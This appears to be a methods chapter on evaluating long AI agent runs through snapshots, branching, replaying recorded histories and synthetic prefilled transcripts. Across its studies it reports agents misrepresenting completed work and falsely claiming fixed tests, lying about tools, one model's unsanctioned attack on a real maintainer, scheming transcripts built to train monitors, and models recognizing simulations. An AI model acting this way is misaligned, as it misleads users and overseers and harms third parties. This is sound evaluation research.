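SPROUT never has to save the contents of memory, but an agent that normally leaves a server running between turns has to work differently. The researcher should therefore apply the same rule against leaving processes running between turns to the original runs and to any full runs used for comparison.

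### Capturing memory and whole machines

CRIU, a Linux tool, saves running processes with their memory and open files. Combined with a copy of the disk, it preserves most of what happens inside the agent's environment. Its main drawback is the amount of data it copies. DeltaBox, a system by Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, reduces the delay by saving while the agent waits for the model:

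1. When an action finishes, the agent's process makes a frozen copy of itself. The two share memory until one of them changes it, so the copy takes only milliseconds.
2. The file system makes its current layer read-only and adds an empty layer for new changes.
3. In the background, while the model is still generating its response, CRIU writes to disk only the memory that has changed since the previous checkpoint.
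4. To go back, the system switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. If it has deleted the frozen copy to free memory, it rebuilds the process from the series of changes on disk.

DeltaBox took 10.8 milliseconds to save and 1.9 to restore. Saving added no delay because it happened while the agent waited for the model's response. DeltaBox does not save the operating system's own state or files outside the folder it manages. All branches on a machine share these, so one branch could affect another, for example by changing a system-wide setting.

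*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies a live container, an isolated group of programs on one machine, including its processes, memory, files and desktop windows. Copies share any memory they haven't changed, so each one adds about 0.5 gigabytes, compared with 1.0 for the Linux checkpointing tool CRIU. The system closes connections to outside services, so each copy must reconnect.

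A snapshot of a whole virtual machine also includes the operating system. Dong and colleagues timed several methods on the same coding tasks:

| Method | Save | Restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy files and replay actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| Copy files and use CRIU | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Whole machine (CubeSandbox) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Whole machine (E2B) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

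DeltaBox's speed is valuable for search methods that return to earlier states dozens of times within a short task. It matters much less in an eight-hour run, where saving the whole machine after each of 400 turns would add about seven minutes at E2B's speed. For a safety researcher, a more complete snapshot is usually more useful than a faster one.

### Undoing changes to remote services

None of these methods can undo a change to a database on someone else's server. Planarian, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combines local snapshots with a record of how to reverse each remote change:

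1. The agent's requests to a remote service go through a proxy, a program that sits between the two. The proxy rejects any request it would be unable to undo.
2. Before a database change, the proxy saves the old rows. Afterwards it records which rows the change affected.
3. To take a snapshot, the system waits for current requests to finish, freezes the local processes and saves them with their files. It also notes the current position in the list of remote changes.
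4. To go back, it undoes the later remote changes in reverse order and then restores the local files and processes.

This made tasks take 1 to 3% longer. The prototype handles only SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

Planarian also has two limits that matter for experiments. First, parallel branches can't use a service that only supports undoing, because they would all be changing the same database. Running sixty two-hour continuations one after another would take five days, so giving each branch its own copy of the database is more practical. Second, Planarian keeps the agent's context when it restores the environment, so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. In an experiment on honesty, the researcher would have to restore the old context too, or the agent would know how its previous attempt ended.

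### Sixty continuations of the coding run

Ten full runs cost $1,000 and yield about four snapshots at hour six, though two to six is common. Running the last 100 turns from a snapshot costs about $33, and loading the 150,000-token history into a new cache adds at most $2. Adding 25% for failed restores and repeated work brings each continuation to about $44. Some repeated work is likely, since in Akewar and Ranjan's short coding tasks, a first checkpoint that preserved 157 seconds of work saved only 100 seconds.

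Sixty continuations, 15 from each snapshot, cost $2,640 and bring the total to $3,640. It would take about 150 full runs, costing $15,000, to produce 60 stuck agents without branching. But the 15 continuations from one snapshot share the same code, the same failing test and the same history of attempts to fix it, so their outcomes are likely to be similar. If outcomes from the same snapshot have a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* snapshots with *m* continuations each are worth

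*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent continuations. With a correlation of 0.2, four groups of 15 are worth 60/3.8, or about 16. The same money would pay for 36 full runs, about 14 of which would contain the broken test. This design is therefore hardly better than not branching at all.

The table compares designs with similar budgets. For the branched designs, it leaves out the endings of the original runs. Counting them would add at most four to any row.

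| Full runs | Snapshots | Continuations from each | Cost | Worth in independent continuations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | None | None | $3,600 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 | $3,640 | 16 |
| 15 | 6 | 8 | $3,612 | 20 |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | $3,760 | 22 |
| 25 | 10 | 3 | $3,820 | 21 |

Even unlimited continuations from four snapshots would be worth only 4/0.2, or 20. The earlier formula for repeats per task also gives the best number of continuations per snapshot. A snapshot costs $250, because only 40% of full runs yield one, so the best number is

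√((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* × 250/44) = √(4 × 5.7) ≈ 5.

To see why more snapshots help, suppose that about one snapshot in five leads to a false report 24% of the time and the others never do. This gives the example's average rate of 5% and correlation of 0.2. With four snapshots, there is a 39% chance that none can lead to a false report, however many branches are run. With eight, that chance falls to 15%.

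The correlation is hard to know in advance, and a pilot with four snapshots can't estimate it well. If it is 0.05, four groups of 15 continuations would give as much information as 35 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they would give as much as 7.5 independent ones, about half what the full runs would give.

Results from SPROUT suggest that branches of a failed run often fail together. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a single attempt solved 42.5% of tasks on average. Restarting failed attempts from selected points raised the total only to 49.6%. The total reached 85.8% when the model, after seeing the test results, also wrote the first step of each branch. Running 32 of these guided branches at once instead of four raised the share of tasks solved only from 75.2% to 77.9% and more than tripled token use. Running up to eight branches in sequence, with a review after each failure, solved 91.2%, so at least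 some of the remaining tasks were solvable.

### Changing one thing

Snapshots are especially useful for comparisons. The researcher continues each snapshot several times with the extra sentence in the instructions and several times without it. Both groups start with the same code and the same broken test, so differences between snapshots largely cancel out.

If the sentence halves the rate of false reports from every snapshot and the correlation is again 0.2, detecting the fall from 5% to 2.5% with 80% power takes about 180 snapshots, with five continuations of each kind from each. The 450 full runs cost $45,000 and the 1,800 continuations cost $79,200, for a total of about $124,000. Without branching, the same comparison would cost about $450,000.

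This design measures only the effect of adding the sentence at hour six. An agent that sees it from the start might run its tests earlier and get stuck less often. Both groups should also be restored runs. If only the runs with the sentence are restored, an effect of the restoration could look like an effect of the sentence.

Akewar and Ranjan used a paired design to measure how much time a checkpoint saves after a failure. They ran 53 pairs on 12 tasks and randomized the order within each pair. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, because repeated runs from the same state are not independent. A second checkpoint, one step after the first, saved no measurable time. But their runs had only three or four steps, and most of the work was in the first, so later checkpoints may well save more time in long runs.

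### Finding the turn where outcomes diverge

Branching can also show when an agent became likely to misreport. Suppose a researcher takes a run that ended in a false report and continues it 20 times from each of turns 300, 350 and 380. If one, two and 15 of those continuations, respectively, end in a false report, something between turns 350 and 380 made a false report much more likely. Branching from more turns within that range can narrow it. Akewar and Ranjan describe a similar method, Causal Agent Replay, which reruns an agent from different steps to find the step responsible for a failure.

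A cheaper way to find candidate turns is to sample only the agent's next action. Chai and colleagues do this for agents that operate phones and computers. If *N* samples contain *nⱼ* copies of action *j*, the disagreement is

*D* = 1 − (sum of *nⱼ*(*nⱼ* − 1)) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

*D* estimates the chance that two samples choose different actions. If four of eight samples rerun the test, three edit the code and one writes the final report, *D* is 1 − 18/56, or 0.68. At turn 300 of the coding run, each sample would cost about 30 cents once the history is in the cache. A high value shows that the agent is undecided, but the choice may not matter. For example, two different commands for running the same test would count as disagreement. So the researcher still needs complete continuations from the selected turns.

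### Changing what the user says

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a method that tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated user and branches on the user's replies instead of the agent's actions. DIVERT saves the conversation, the agent, the database, the simulated user and the random seed before each user turn. A language model picks the turn where a different reply would change the agent's behavior most and writes three alternatives. DIVERT then continues the conversation with the alternative least similar to the original reply.

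In one conversation, the agent refused to cancel a reservation because the customer couldn't prove they had insurance. In a branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the reservation even though its records showed no insurance.

With 12 conversations per task, DIVERT found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 for complete conversations. It found at least one failure in 81 tasks, compared with 78 for complete conversations. When the researchers branched at the selected turns but let the simulated user reply as usual, they found failures in only 75 tasks. Repeating a conversation from the middle saved tokens but explored fewer situations.

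DIVERT looks for user replies that cause trouble, so its failure rate does not estimate how often an agent fails with ordinary users. The simulated users are also imperfect. A model judged that about 25% of the altered messages didn't match the user's purpose, compared with 28% of the original messages.

### Estimating very rare events

Multilevel splitting, which dates from work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, estimates the rate of an event that is too rare to appear in ordinary runs. The researcher defines levels that lead towards the event and branches the runs that reach each one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) expresses the event's rate as the product of the higher rates at which runs pass from one level to the next. The milestone method for partial credit also multiplies rates, but splitting starts each stage only from states that the agent reached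 by itself, so a person's polished solution can't distort the estimate.

In the coding run, the first level could be the broken test, and the second could be a progress note in which the agent wrongly reports that the test is fixed. Agents write such notes in 10% of stuck runs.

1. Fifty full runs produce 20 with a broken test.
2. Five continuations from each of these make 100, and 10 of them contain a false note.
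3. Ten continuations from each false note make another 100, and 32 end in a false report.

The estimate is 20/50 × 10/100 × 32/100, or 1.3%. It costs at most $13,800, whereas getting 32 such reports from full runs would take about 2,500 runs and $250,000. But the 32 reports come from only ten false notes, so they are much less informative than 32 independent ones.

The estimate is also below the true rate of 2% because it misses agents that make a false report without first writing a false note. Splitting works only if every route to the event passes through every level. Here the researcher could use the broken test as the only level, or count the reports that skip the second level and add them.

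The number of branches at each split has to suit the share of runs that reach the next level. According to *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016), too few branches make the estimate vary widely, and too many make the computation grow exponentially. If half the runs reach the next level and each of those splits into ten, the number of runs grows fivefold at every level. Splitting each into two would keep the number steady.

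*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) gives importance sampling as the main alternative to splitting. Importance sampling makes the rare event more likely, then corrects the result with weights. A few cases with very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. It would also require changing how the agent chooses its actions, which splitting does not.

### What can go wrong

Expired connections are a common problem. If a login has run out or a database connection has closed, the restored agent's first command may fail with an error the original agent never saw. The agent might honestly report that it couldn't run the test, which would lower the rate of false reports for the wrong reason. Before starting any branches, the researcher should restore a snapshot, run the test suite and check that it fails in the same way as before.

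Outside services can also change between the original run and the branch. A package site may offer a new version that fixes the broken test, or the model's provider may update the model. Running the branches soon after the original runs reduces this risk. Saved copies of websites and packages also help, but they don't cover requests that the original agent never made.

Choosing snapshots because they look interesting creates a larger bias. In the example, 5% of all stuck runs end in a false report, compared with 32% of those with a false progress note. A researcher who branches only from runs with such a note would overestimate the overall rate sixfold. The researcher can avoid this by saving every run automatically and choosing snapshots by a rule written in advance, such as the first turn after a test has failed three times. The rule must use only what has happened by that turn. Selecting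 only runs where the agent never fixed the test, for example, would leave out states from which it sometimes can.

A rate measured from snapshots applies only to runs that reach the same situation. If 3 of 60 continuations from snapshots of stuck runs end in a false report, the estimated rate is 5% among stuck runs. To get the overall rate, the researcher has to multiply this by the share of all runs that get stuck. Here that share is 4 out of 10, which gives an overall rate of 2%. With ten full runs, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and adding more branches does not narrow that range.

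## Restarting recorded runs with a different model

A researcher who has saved a run can also hand it to a different model. In the coding example, an old agent's run could supply the first six hours, and a new model could take over just after the test fails. The new model reads the old agent's turns as if they were its own. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has used this idea to forecast how the model will behave after release, mostly in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but one was wrong by a factor of 21.

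### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use conversations with a model already in use, *Y*, to forecast the behavior of an unreleased model, *X*:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including *Y*'s reply.
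2. Have *X* write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and measure how often each kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade *X*'s real conversations in the same way and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives three main reasons for using real conversations. Test prompts written with particular kinds of misbehavior in mind can miss other kinds, they don't show how often misbehavior occurs in ordinary use, and models often recognize them as tests. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real or as tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

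### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were mainly disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty.

They first checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right, and compared them with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The existing test covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Across those nine categories and three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

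The extremism category accounts for part of the gap between the two methods. Three of the existing test's six misses were in this category, where it measured a rate of zero for every model, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as misses. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the existing test scores seven out of ten.

The guess that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's is harder to beat. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat it, but the result did not support the hypothesis (*p* = 0.66). They had revised the forecasts after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes, and the original forecasts also failed the test. The table shows four of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

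| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But its forecast for fabricated facts was too low by more than half, which cancelled out the first forecast's gain in the overall score. The 21-fold error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

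Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the no-change guess in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because choosing those categories guarantees that the no-change guess is wrong by at least that factor. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which categories will change that much.

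### Unfaithful environments and borrowed histories

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation generates replies differently from the real product, or because people's conversations with *Y* differ from those they will have with *X*. Running *X* on its own real conversations after the release separates the two. Let *r*(*X*→*Y*) be the rate of misbehavior when *X* continues conversations from *Y*, *r*(*X*→*X*) the rate when it continues its own, and *r*(*X*) the rate in real use. Then

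*r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*) = [*r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*X*→*X*)] × [*r*(*X*→*X*) / *r*(*X*)].

The first ratio on the right is the error from borrowed histories. The second is the error from the environment, because its numerator and denominator use the same model and histories and differ only in how replies are generated. For GPT-5.4, borrowed histories alone never caused an error much larger than a factor of 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast.

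Williams and colleagues suspect that the largest errors arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies worked differently from ChatGPT's own, a problem they have since fixed. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. When restarting another model's conversations, choosing the most recent ones may therefore reduce the error.

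Borrowed histories could matter much more in long agent runs, where nearly all of the history is the agent's own work. Suppose the false progress notes in the earlier example, which appear in 10% of stuck runs, raise the old agent's rate of false reports when stuck from 2% to 5%. A new model might never write such a note but might be just as likely as the old agent to go along with an existing one. Its true rate of false reports when stuck would then be 2%, but continuing the old agent's runs would give an estimate of 5%.

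The researcher can check for this by reporting results separately for histories with and without a false note. The share of runs that get stuck also comes from the old agent, so estimating the new model's overall rate still requires some full runs.

### Imitating tool results

To continue an agent's run, the new model needs working tools. If the researcher saved a snapshot, they can restore the environment, but records of real work rarely come with one. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model read each tool call and supply a plausible result. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 took over, and another copy of GPT-5.4 imitated the tools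 with the help of four aids:

- The original continuation of the task. If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as the original agent, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt the result for a similar call. This also reproduces temporary faults, such as a service that was down. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so leaving them out could make the new model look safer.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there for real if they don't need a network or other outside systems.
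- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can see what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared history and two continuations, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

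This shows that one judge could not reliably tell the two apart. The judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may share blind spots, although the team spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both. The average could also hide a weakness, because copying recorded results works well while the new model does what the old one did but helps less when the new model tries something different. Safety researchers often care about those cases.

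Comparing the simulation's rates of misbehavior with known real rates is a more direct check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded tasks, the simulated rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is evidence that the simulation is accurate for a model whose behavior was already known, but it does not show that the forecasts for GPT-5.5 were right.

Small mistakes in simulated tool results also add up. If each result has a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, 63% of 100-turn continuations will contain at least one contradiction. In the coding run, a single invented line showing that the test passed could lead an honest agent to make a false report, so the simulator should actually run the project's tests.

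OpenAI has continued to use the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement might come from Astra recognizing the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested both models on made-up scenarios with a different tool simulator. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol.

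### Restarting in the middle of the work

Deployment simulation always restarts at a user message. The coding run has only one, at the beginning, so restarting there would leave no history to reuse, and the simulator would have to supply 400 turns of tool results. The researcher instead has to cut the run partway through and restart from there.

One new response isn't enough either, because the final report comes about 100 turns after the test fails. Williams and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But in a chat the user steers the conversation after every reply, while an agent can build on its own mistakes for hours. No one has yet tested whether the method can predict behavior that far ahead.

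The UK AI Security Institute has restarted a recorded run in the middle to find out why an agent misbehaved. During its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack on a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model had described this person as simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Perhaps it simply lacked the information to know better. Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation as follows:

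1. They compacted the recorded run just before a key event and corrected misleading wording in the summary.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was real and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.
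4. They repeated the continuation 25 times for each number of additions.

With more additions, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three out of 25. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Because the model's answers didn't match its actions, asking a model what it would do is also a poor substitute for letting it continue the task.

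All the replays start from the same recorded run, so they can't show how often such a situation arises. Models that notice the simulation are also hard to study this way. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for that reason. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, possibly in part because it suspected a test of its alignment.

The same design could show whether the coding agent misreads the test log or knows that its report is false. The researcher would take a run that ended in a false report, stop it just before the report, and add to the history a clear statement that the test still fails. If the agent still reports success, but a separate copy of the agent answers correctly when asked about the test, misreading is an unlikely cause.

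Testing the effect of the added statement takes few continuations if the starting point is well chosen. In the earlier example, 15 of 20 branches from turn 380 ended in a false report. About 25 continuations with the statement and 25 without it are enough to detect a halving of a rate that high. Each continuation lasts only 20 turns, so all 50 would cost less than $500.

### Public conversations as a substitute

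Recent conversations with real users are private, so outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's experiment. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of chats that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to release.

The old WildChat conversations worked better than you might expect. Williams and colleagues found that estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, they could also use WildChat to identify which of two models misbehaved less, where chance would give 50%.

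A model's full reasoning can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate, but outside researchers usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The method did much worse on six behaviors connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure must use a different measure from the average error factor of 3.6, because that average covers eight behaviors, including these six, and an error factor can't be below 1. A large gap would still be unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The public coding sessions in SWE-chat, which Transluce searched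 for overselling, are closer to agents' work, but forecasts based on them would need a separate check against real use.

### Behavior too rare for the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it.

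The auditor can also miss a new kind of misbehavior that is in the sample. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues concluded from about 700,000 real conversations that no new kind occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes the auditor finds every kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for the auditor's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

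A researcher studying long runs will have far fewer histories. If the new model makes false reports 5% of the time, and the researcher continues each of 40 recorded runs in which the coding agent got stuck, one time each, there is a 13% chance of seeing no false reports. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the histories that are likely to lead to misbehavior and correcting for that choice afterwards. But if a behavior depends on an ability only the new model has, the old histories may never give the new model an opportunity to show it.

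## Placing an agent in a synthetic history

If no recorded run contains the right situation, a researcher can write a prefilled history, inventing the agent's earlier turns and letting the model continue from them. In the coding example, the agent could start at hour six with a failing test, without anyone having run the first six hours. This is the fastest way to reach a late situation, but the researcher can easily invent one that would never occur.

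### Building the history

1. Define the situation by what has happened so far. "The test has failed three times and the agent has tried two fixes" is specific enough to build, but "the agent is under pressure" is not.
2. Write the earlier turns, or have a model generate them. One model can write the whole transcript in a single response, or one can play the agent while another invents the tool results.
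3. Build an environment that matches. If the agent edits a file in the history, the file must contain that edit. Where possible, run the commands in the history and paste in their real output.
4. Check the realism, using a person or a model that looks for signs of invention.
5. Give the tested model the history, with the same tools and instructions as in a real run, and let it continue until it has had a chance to misbehave.

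Matching the environment is usually most of the work, because the agent's next command could expose a contradiction.

### Refining transcripts against a discriminator

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, needed examples of agents that secretly work against their users, which current models rarely do unprompted. Their STRIDE method generates such transcripts:

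1. A scenario specifies the setting, the user's task, a misaligned goal, and whether the agent hides that goal and achieves it. The researchers wrote 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 misaligned goals.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the whole transcript, including the tool results, in one response.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 acts as the discriminator, a model that tries to tell invented transcripts from real ones. It scores the realism from 1 to 10 and lists the evidence on both sides. In the prompt, a researcher claims to have forgotten whether the transcript is synthetic, so that both answers seem plausible.
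4. If the score is below 7, Gemini revises the transcript using the feedback. Most transcripts pass within three or four rounds, and the method gives up after 15.
5. Gemini marks the messages that contain the misbehavior. Claude then checks the transcript against the scenario and these marks, and the researchers keep only transcripts with perfect scores.

In early versions, the discriminator flagged the misbehavior itself as unrealistic, so the generator removed it. Storf and colleagues fixed this by instructing both models to ignore the misaligned actions when judging and improving realism. The same problem could occur in the coding example if the discriminator rated the history unrealistic because a competent agent would have fixed the test.

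*OSynth* (2026), which uses a similar loop to produce synthetic meeting transcripts, reports two other problems. When a single Claude model wrote, revised and judged the transcripts, it approved them too easily, so the researchers switched to a judge from a different model family. Each revision also shortened the transcripts, which is a particular problem when building a long history.

STRIDE's transcripts have a median of 12 turns and about 4,500 tokens. The coding run's history at hour six is 150,000 tokens, 33 times as long, and each extra turn could introduce a contradiction. Storf and colleagues also built Gloom, in which one model plays the agent and another simulates its tools. Its transcripts are longer, at about 21,800 tokens, but still far shorter than the coding run's history.

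Monitors tuned on these transcripts could also detect misbehavior in agents that ran real code under secret instructions to misbehave, so the synthetic misbehavior must resemble theirs in some way useful for detection. That resemblance doesn't show that an agent would accept such a transcript as its own past.

### Goal drift in an agent's own runs

Two studies of goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned goal over time, show how much a result can change when an agent is given a history it didn't produce. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund, in runs that could exceed 100,000 tokens. The system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent toward profit. In a harder version, the agent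 first had to pursue profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 steps, then notice that it had reached a target and switch back to its assigned goal.

Let *φ* be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, and *φ*_b the same share in a baseline run without pressure. The drift score is

*φ*_b − *φ*, or zero if this is negative.

An agent scores 0.2 if it invests 60% of its budget correctly, compared with 80% in the baseline. A separate score measures failure to sell the wrong stocks after the temporary phase. Each result is averaged over 20 random seeds.

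All four models drifted in some setting. When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly. With that stronger wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for its purchases in all 240 runs that included a temporary goal phase, even when the phase exceeded 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps.

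Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with artificial text to find out why agents drifted. In one test, a single user message repeated one token until it was as long as the original phase. Agents mostly drifted much less than before, so distance from the instructions is unlikely to be the main cause. In another test, random strings replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Drift rose with the number of nonsense turns, which is consistent with the agent copying the pattern of its earlier behavior.

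They conclude that pattern-matching is the main mechanism, but call this test only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Another weakness is that an agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted a different goal.

Arike and colleagues also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history. When Sonnet continued GPT-4o mini's history, its drift score for purchases was above zero for the first time. The individual differences were usually not significant.

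### Goal drift inherited from another model

Menon, Saebo and colleagues made this kind of swap their main experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They gave newer models a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its profit goal, and the newer models continued it for 10 steps. They used ten seeds per experiment.

| Model | Its own 30-step runs | After GPT-4o mini's drifted history |
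| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Consistently returned to the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Typically identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift and generally increased it |

In a version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps of taking over. The other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly required agents to use the whole budget, including current holdings. But unclear instructions can produce similar behavior. Under pressure, GPT-5-mini struggled until the prompt included that requirement.

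All the continuations in the table start from one GPT-4o mini run, so they can't show how models respond to drifted histories in general. The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a history written under pressure.

A model's own history can also mislead it. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched to the new goal, although it had followed GPT-4o mini's drift in the earlier test.

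The newer models hardly drifted in their own runs, so a model that works alone may never reach the drifted state it inherited in the experiment. The result is more directly relevant when one model takes over another's work.

### How often models recognize inserted text

A model might behave well in a synthetic history only because it notices that someone else wrote the earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on 500 STRIDE transcripts of serious misbehavior, such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging research:

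1. They picked a random message from the last quarter of those marked as evidence of misbehavior, and cut the transcript just before it.
2. They gave the tested model the rest as its own history, with the original tools, and collected one response.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that response continued the misbehavior and whether it contained a confession, meaning an explicit acknowledgment that the earlier actions were wrong.
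4. They asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages ("me") or someone had inserted them ("not me").

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehavior in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%. The larger but slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Release date predicted the results better than size did.

Models confessed much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 confessed in 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. A model can therefore stop misbehaving without telling the user what has already happened, so researchers need to measure both whether it stops and whether it confesses.

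Newer models may do better because they are better aligned or better at spotting misbehavior. They may also be better at recognizing inserted text or a test. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts, but this figure has no control, because it is hard to get transcripts in which Opus itself misbehaved so seriously. On ordinary software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful runs. Without a control, a high rate of "not me" answers is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes inserted text.

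Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled test on harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that the model answered consistently across seven wordings, then inserted arguments for the other option. Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text as inserted. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

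Models rarely mention such suspicions unprompted. In a test where 14 models had to continue a conversation, each mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, whether or not the researchers had replaced an earlier turn. When the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.6 rated a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time.

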